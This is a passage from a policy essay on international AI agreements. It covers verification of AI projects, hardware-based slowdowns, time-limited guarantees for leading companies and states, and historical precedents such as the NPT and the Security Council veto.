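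Governments would also lack a signal as clear as a missile launch. Radar can detect incoming missiles, and each nuclear power knows that the other can detect them. Evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a training log that one group of experts found alarming and another found harmless. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier proposal in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.

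Plan A calls for publishing research activity as it happens, so that rival companies, scientists and governments can all check it for signs of danger. That would probably expose reckless work at a declared data centre faster than monthly inspections would. It would not expose a hidden data centre, and experts might still disagree about what the published activity showed. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, a few days of argument could delay a response until it was too late.

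AI might eventually make the threat more believable. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres automatically when they detect a violation. *Freeing Thucydides*, a post on LessWrong, describes how AI could enforce agreements between states more generally, because AI might follow fixed rules more dependably than any human institution. Leaders would have to trust such a system with their economies or weapons, and a false alarm could be disastrous. The post also concedes that one country might gain a decisive advantage before the system was ready.

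Reliable lie detection might also help. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the scenario's claim that it would make agreements more stable, because a leader who refused to be tested would need an excuse. But an agreement signed soon would have to last for years without any of these tools.

### Would slowing AI make promises believable?

The best reply to all these worries is that a slowdown would also slow the shift in power. Under the bargaining condition, a gradual loss of power leaves room for a deal that a sudden loss rules out. Kokotajlo makes the same point about AI, arguing that a country six months behind is not in great danger at an ordinary pace, but that six months could become an enormous gap during an intelligence explosion. A five-year promise could therefore be believable under something like Amodei's "speed limits", though it would not be in a race.

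Forethought describes how such a deal might enforce itself. Both countries would grow in proportion and punish small violations before they became large ones. This would work only if each could see what the other was building, no single violation could be decisive, and both cared enough about future cooperation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union followed a related logic, limiting defences against nuclear missiles so that both countries stayed vulnerable and neither could safely attack.

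Whether a slowdown meets those conditions depends on what it slows. If it freezes algorithms while computing power grows a hundredfold, it only postpones the shift in power, and one violation could bring on the whole shift at once. Davidson leans towards initially banning new data centres and chip factories instead, while letting software improve slowly. A country that broke that deal would need time to build more computers. Adding data centres later, if the ban proved too restrictive, would also be much easier than demolishing existing ones.

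Kokotajlo calls limiting hardware a reasonable alternative but prefers Plan A's approach of scaling up through hardware, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and partly because safer AI designs may need more computing power. Davidson agrees that Plan A's approach is probably safer for controlling the AI. But a limit on hardware looks better for keeping promises between rivals, because they can count data centres more easily than they can track new algorithms, and a rival that cheated could not add data centres overnight.

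Even a well-designed slowdown has to begin with an agreement signed during the race. Kokotajlo warns that a company could make a breakthrough in the middle of negotiations. The United States and China may also want a deal at different times. Plan A says the party falling behind generally has more reason to want one, and Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is more likely to hold out because it is ahead. He thinks Beijing probably also believes it will gain by waiting, in which case neither government feels much urgency.

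A short freeze might avoid part of this problem. Kokotajlo says the two governments could start one with today's technology by switching off their AI chips and having inspectors touch the chips to confirm they were cold. The freeze would be expensive because idle chips would earn nothing. He estimates that a crash programme to build data centres with proper monitoring would take 6 to 18 months. During that time, neither government would need to trust a ten-year promise, because each could keep checking the other's declared chips and restart its own if the other cheated. They could negotiate the longer guarantees while the balance of power was changing less.

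Those guarantees should probably still be short, since Plan A gives its own deal about a 50 per cent chance of dissolving or badly degrading before 2040. Past agreements have varied widely in how long they lasted. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, whereas the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a 50 per cent risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk would be about 7 per cent a year, and a five-year promise would have roughly a 70 per cent chance of surviving. The declining party in the earlier bargaining example needed about 61 per cent confidence, so it could accept the five-year promise but would have to refuse a ten-year one, which would have only a 50 per cent chance.

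## Would the guarantees entrench the incumbents?

A five-year guarantee might win an incumbent's consent but last longer than five years. The holder would have more votes, money or information than anyone else during that time, and could use them to get an extension. In South Africa, the ANC's voters were waiting for power-sharing to expire and could have punished a party that prolonged it. International control of AI has no such electorate. If the United States held a majority in a joint project until 2032, other governments would have the right to take over after that, but the treaty would have barred them from running their own frontier projects for years. They would rely on the project for their best AI, and many would also rely on Washington for their defence. Renewing the American majority might look safer to them than opposing it.

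The danger is smaller with companies because their protected status would depend on national laws, which voters can elect a legislature to repeal. But a protected company would have more money to spend on elections, and the regulator might need the company's engineers to explain the technology.

### Constitutions that dictatorships left behind

Outgoing dictatorships have often protected their members under the democracies that followed. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, examined 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, or 66 per cent, the new democracy began under a constitution that a dictatorship had adopted. Such a constitution might give former officials seats in parliament or immunity from prosecution, tilt the electoral system towards their parties, and require very large majorities to amend it.

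The new democracies annulled 26 of these 80 constitutions, including 16 within three years of the transition, though Colombia took 33 years and Sweden 63. Counting amendments of any size as well, they changed 50 of the 80. Another eight democracies collapsed before making any change. The remaining 22 still had the original text in 2006, although a few, such as Liberia, had only just become democratic.

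Some beneficiaries used their position to strengthen it. Kenya's ruling party agreed in 1998 to let civil society guide constitutional change, then gave that power back to the parliament it dominated. Bolivia's parliament responded to popular pressure for change in 1993 and 1994 by raising the majorities needed to amend the constitution.

The estimated rate of constitutional change was about two and a half times as high after the former dictator died. Albertus and Menaldo suggest that the old regime's surviving members then found it harder to organise, and that their successors had less to fear from reform. AI companies and leading states have no natural lifespan, and a company would keep its seat even if its founder retired.

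The inherited constitutions also went with less redistribution from rich to poor. Compared with democracies that had written their own constitutions, those that had inherited one from a dictatorship differed as follows:

| Share of GDP | Average across all countries studied | Difference under an inherited constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Government consumption | 18.5% | 1.8 points lower |
| Spending on education, health and housing | 6.0% | 0.5 points lower |
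| Taxes on income, profits and capital gains | 6.7% | 0.6 points lower |

The constitutions may not have caused all of this. A ruling group strong enough to dictate a constitution may also be strong enough to resist taxes without one. Albertus and Menaldo control for lasting differences between countries and for the type of dictatorship that came before, but a group's strength can change over time in ways that are hard to measure. In an earlier study of 1972 to 2008, *Gaming Democracy* (2013), they found that democracy brought more redistribution only where the old elites were politically weak during the transition.

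The 66 per cent figure also includes constitutions whose drafters could not have been planning their own exit. Mexico is among the 80, but revolutionaries wrote its constitution in 1917 and its transition came in 2000. Few constitutions have an end date, so these figures are better evidence of how long privileges last without a sunset clause than of whether sunset clauses work.

If the elites' strength mattered most, the timing of an AI agreement is important. A leading state that negotiated while its rivals were far behind would probably get a more generous guarantee and would be better able to keep it.

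### The Security Council veto and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1945 the United Nations Charter gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its main decisions. Smaller countries objected, but the great powers would not join without the veto. As a concession, the Charter required the General Assembly to consider, at its tenth annual session, whether to hold a conference to review the whole document.

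In 1955 the UN General Assembly agreed to hold a conference to review the Charter "at an appropriate time", but it never has. Even if it did, all five permanent members would have to ratify any change to the Charter, so each could block the loss of its own veto. Britain and France have kept theirs despite losing their empires. The veto's survival is a reason to distrust promises of review, but not sunset clauses, because the veto never had an end date.

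The NPT did have a time limit. It took effect in 1970 and recognised only five nuclear-weapon states, the same five countries that held vetoes. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Some countries without the bomb, including West Germany and Italy, did not want to renounce it forever. The treaty was therefore set to run for 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

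When the members met in 1995, Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries wanted a series of 25-year extensions, which would have let them threaten to end the treaty if the five made too little progress on disarmament. Instead, the conference extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. In return, countries without nuclear weapons got stronger reviews every five years and a list of disarmament goals, including a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force, and all five still have nuclear weapons.

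The five had no veto over this extension. The other members accepted it largely because they did not want to risk losing a treaty that also kept their neighbours from getting the bomb. An AI treaty could create the same dilemma if the leader's extra votes and the limits on dangerous AI expired together, because members would have to renew the votes to keep the limits. Drafters could avoid this by letting the extra votes expire while the limits stayed in force.

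### The objections of 2026

The companies' proposals for a slowdown drew similar objections. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised one in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published the day after Amodei's September essay. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies both writing the safety standards and deciding how fast the technology advances. He argues that an exemption from competition law would make them a cartel.

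One of Gomez's two precedents is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised three firms whose credit ratings would count under its rules, but it did not publish criteria for others to qualify. According to Gomez, there were still only three firms 25 years later. The SEC had recognised several others by then, but mergers had brought the number back to three. The firms charged the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison applies most directly to outside evaluators that AI companies choose and pay themselves.

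The other precedent is the European Union's 1985 exemption for carmakers, which had argued that cars were too complex and too important for safety to let just anyone sell and service them. When the exemption expired in 1995, the European Commission replaced it with a similar one, and it adopted much stricter terms only in 2002. The end date forced regulators to review the privilege but did not remove it.

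Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez criticises, but people with other interests have made the same complaint. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI, and cite the companies' public statements as evidence. A broad exemption could prevent such lawsuits, which would make a useful slowdown safer to organise but remove one of the few ways outsiders can challenge a harmful one.

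China's state-run press has applied the argument to countries. In Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), the analyst Zhang Xiaorong says the front-runners want to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University adds that established companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits more easily than newcomers, so requiring them would slow competitors more than the leaders. The newspaper also cites Anthropic's spending on computing power, including a $45 billion agreement with the data-centre company Nscale, as evidence that Anthropic does not expect to slow down.

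Liu's point about costs is sound. If audits cost $50 million a year, the expense would be negligible for a company worth more than $1 trillion but would take a quarter of the revenue of a challenger earning $200 million. Amodei's June proposal would spare small developers, because its tests apply only above a threshold of computing power, but a challenger would face the cost just as it began to catch up, unless the government paid for the audits. The spending on computers is weaker evidence, since Anthropic could use them to serve customers during a slowdown.

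The companies do not seem to have replied directly to Gomez or the Global Times, but some of their statements are relevant to the charge. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed federal safety standards and said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to address safety. Anthropic opposes some protections that an entrenched company would want, such as a ban on stricter state laws.

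Amodei comes closest to answering the charge of protecting American dominance with an analogy to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent. Both superpowers could accept those treaties because they were roughly equal. A speed limit that left China behind would not offer Beijing the same security.

### Who would write the rules?

The research institute Brookings suggests a partial answer to Gomez. At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives proposed a common framework for setting standards, in which companies would share oversight with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 accept the offer, but add governments and civil society to the standard-setting process and make the standards enforceable. Companies would then contribute their expertise without controlling the outcome.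 Smaller AI companies would need to take part too, because officials and campaigners may not notice when a technical standard favours one company's methods.

Including everyone affected by a joint project is harder. Forethought calls its list of founding members "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine founders have about 9 per cent of the world's people but would hold 67 per cent of the equity. Forethought also tells American readers that one reason for the United States to join is that the plan would let it "entrench its dominance in AI".

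Forethought defends an American majority on the grounds that the alternative may be a single country making all the decisions, in which case even an unfair project could leave the rest of the world better off. But that argument justifies the majority only while the alternative remains likely, so the end date matters much more.

### Racing to qualify

Rewards for incumbents could also make the race worse before any agreement took effect. Suppose every company at the frontier on the day of signing would receive a guarantee worth $300 billion. A company just behind could spend $100 billion on a larger model for a 50 per cent chance of qualifying. Its expected reward would be $150 billion, so the spending would pay off even if the model never earned anything. A government might likewise build a national AI project to get a founder's seat.

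The leaders would have a reason to delay. As in the earlier example, a company's buyout price rises as it spends more on the race. A leading state that expected its advantage to grow could also hold out for more votes.

A fixed eligibility date in the past would stop outsiders from racing to qualify. The NPT recognised as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. It opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could gain that status by testing a bomb in the eighteen months between. AI negotiators could similarly base eligibility on the computing power each company or country had on a date before the talks were announced. Companies that expected talks might try to guess the date, so governments would have to choose it early. The guarantee should also be non-transferable, or a latecomer could buy a company that qualified.

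An eligibility date set in the past does nothing to win over those it excludes. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, and never joined the treaty. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with such outsiders, giving it an important benefit of membership without requiring it to give up its bombs. An AI developer that reached the frontier after the eligibility date might also hold out for special terms, especially if it had found a cheaper way to train dangerous models.

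The date would not stop eligible leaders from stalling either. A government could reduce its offer every few months, as Germany did with payments for closing coal plants. That would put pressure on companies, but much less on the United States or China, which nobody can force to accept limits.

There is also a moral objection to paying the companies that did most to create the danger. An early cut-off avoids rewarding further racing but still rewards past racing, and developers of the next dangerous technology may expect the same treatment. Governments could limit this effect by keeping cash payments small and offering incumbents permission to operate safely and information about rivals' compliance.

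### Making the end date hold

A privilege should end unless members act to extend it. Otherwise the country with the most votes can keep its privileges by stalling, as Intelsat's interim terms allowed. The treaty should also state what happens when a privilege ends. For example, a new voting formula could take effect automatically on the expiry date, while inspections and limits on training continued. Members would then not need to extend the old majority to avoid chaos.

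A firm end date reduces a guarantee's value to its holder by less than it might seem. If owners or governments value next year's benefit at nine-tenths of this year's, as in the bargaining example, the early years matter most, so five years of a privilege are worth 41 per cent as much as having it forever, and ten years are worth 65 per cent. A government that expects AI to make it dominant in year six would value the later years more, and its insistence on a longer term would warn the other parties that it may expect this.

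A duty to renegotiate is weak by itself, as the UN's failure to hold its Charter review conference shows. It is more useful alongside automatic expiry, because the holder of a guarantee then has to negotiate to keep any of it. The talks should begin well before the expiry date, so that other members do not have to accept a bad offer at the last minute.

The leader's votes could also fall in steps. Intelsat's definitive agreement capped any member at 40 per cent, but a cap could keep falling each year without a new treaty. Suppose the American share in Forethought's project started at 52 per cent and fell by four points a year, with the votes going to other members. Ordinary decisions would need a majority and major ones two-thirds:

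| Years after signing | US share of votes | Can it pass ordinary decisions alone? | Can it block major decisions alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 48% | No | Yes |
| 4 | 36% | No | Yes |
| 5 | 32% | No | No |

Washington would lose its majority after a year but keep its veto for almost five. The other members would find out early whether Washington was willing to give up votes on schedule. But votes would matter less if the project's data centres stayed where they were. Forethought would put half of them in the United States, so new ones would have to be built elsewhere as the American share of the votes fell.

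Benefits for non-members make exclusion less harmful. Forethought's offer of AI access and equity to countries in good standing is partly meant to discourage them from stealing models or racing. But benefits can make a country dependent on the project. A government whose hospitals and tax offices ran on the project's AI might not dare to oppose the project's largest member. The benefits would be safer if a fixed formula set them and no single member could withdraw them.

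Finally, the holder of a privilege should have no vote on extending it. If companies bought all the equity on sale under Forethought's plan and the countries in good standing could vote their reserved 10 points, 25 points would remain without the United States. A two-thirds vote for an extension would require 16.7 points. The other eight founders have only 15, so they would need support from outside the founding group, which would give the excluded countries a say on the question that matters most to them.

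Even this might not be enough, because countries without a privilege can choose to prolong it, as the NPT extension shows. The treaty could therefore allow only one extension, of perhaps a year. Washington might also ignore a vote, so the other members would need to keep hold of something Washington could not quickly replace, such as the Dutch machines for making advanced chips, until it had handed over control.
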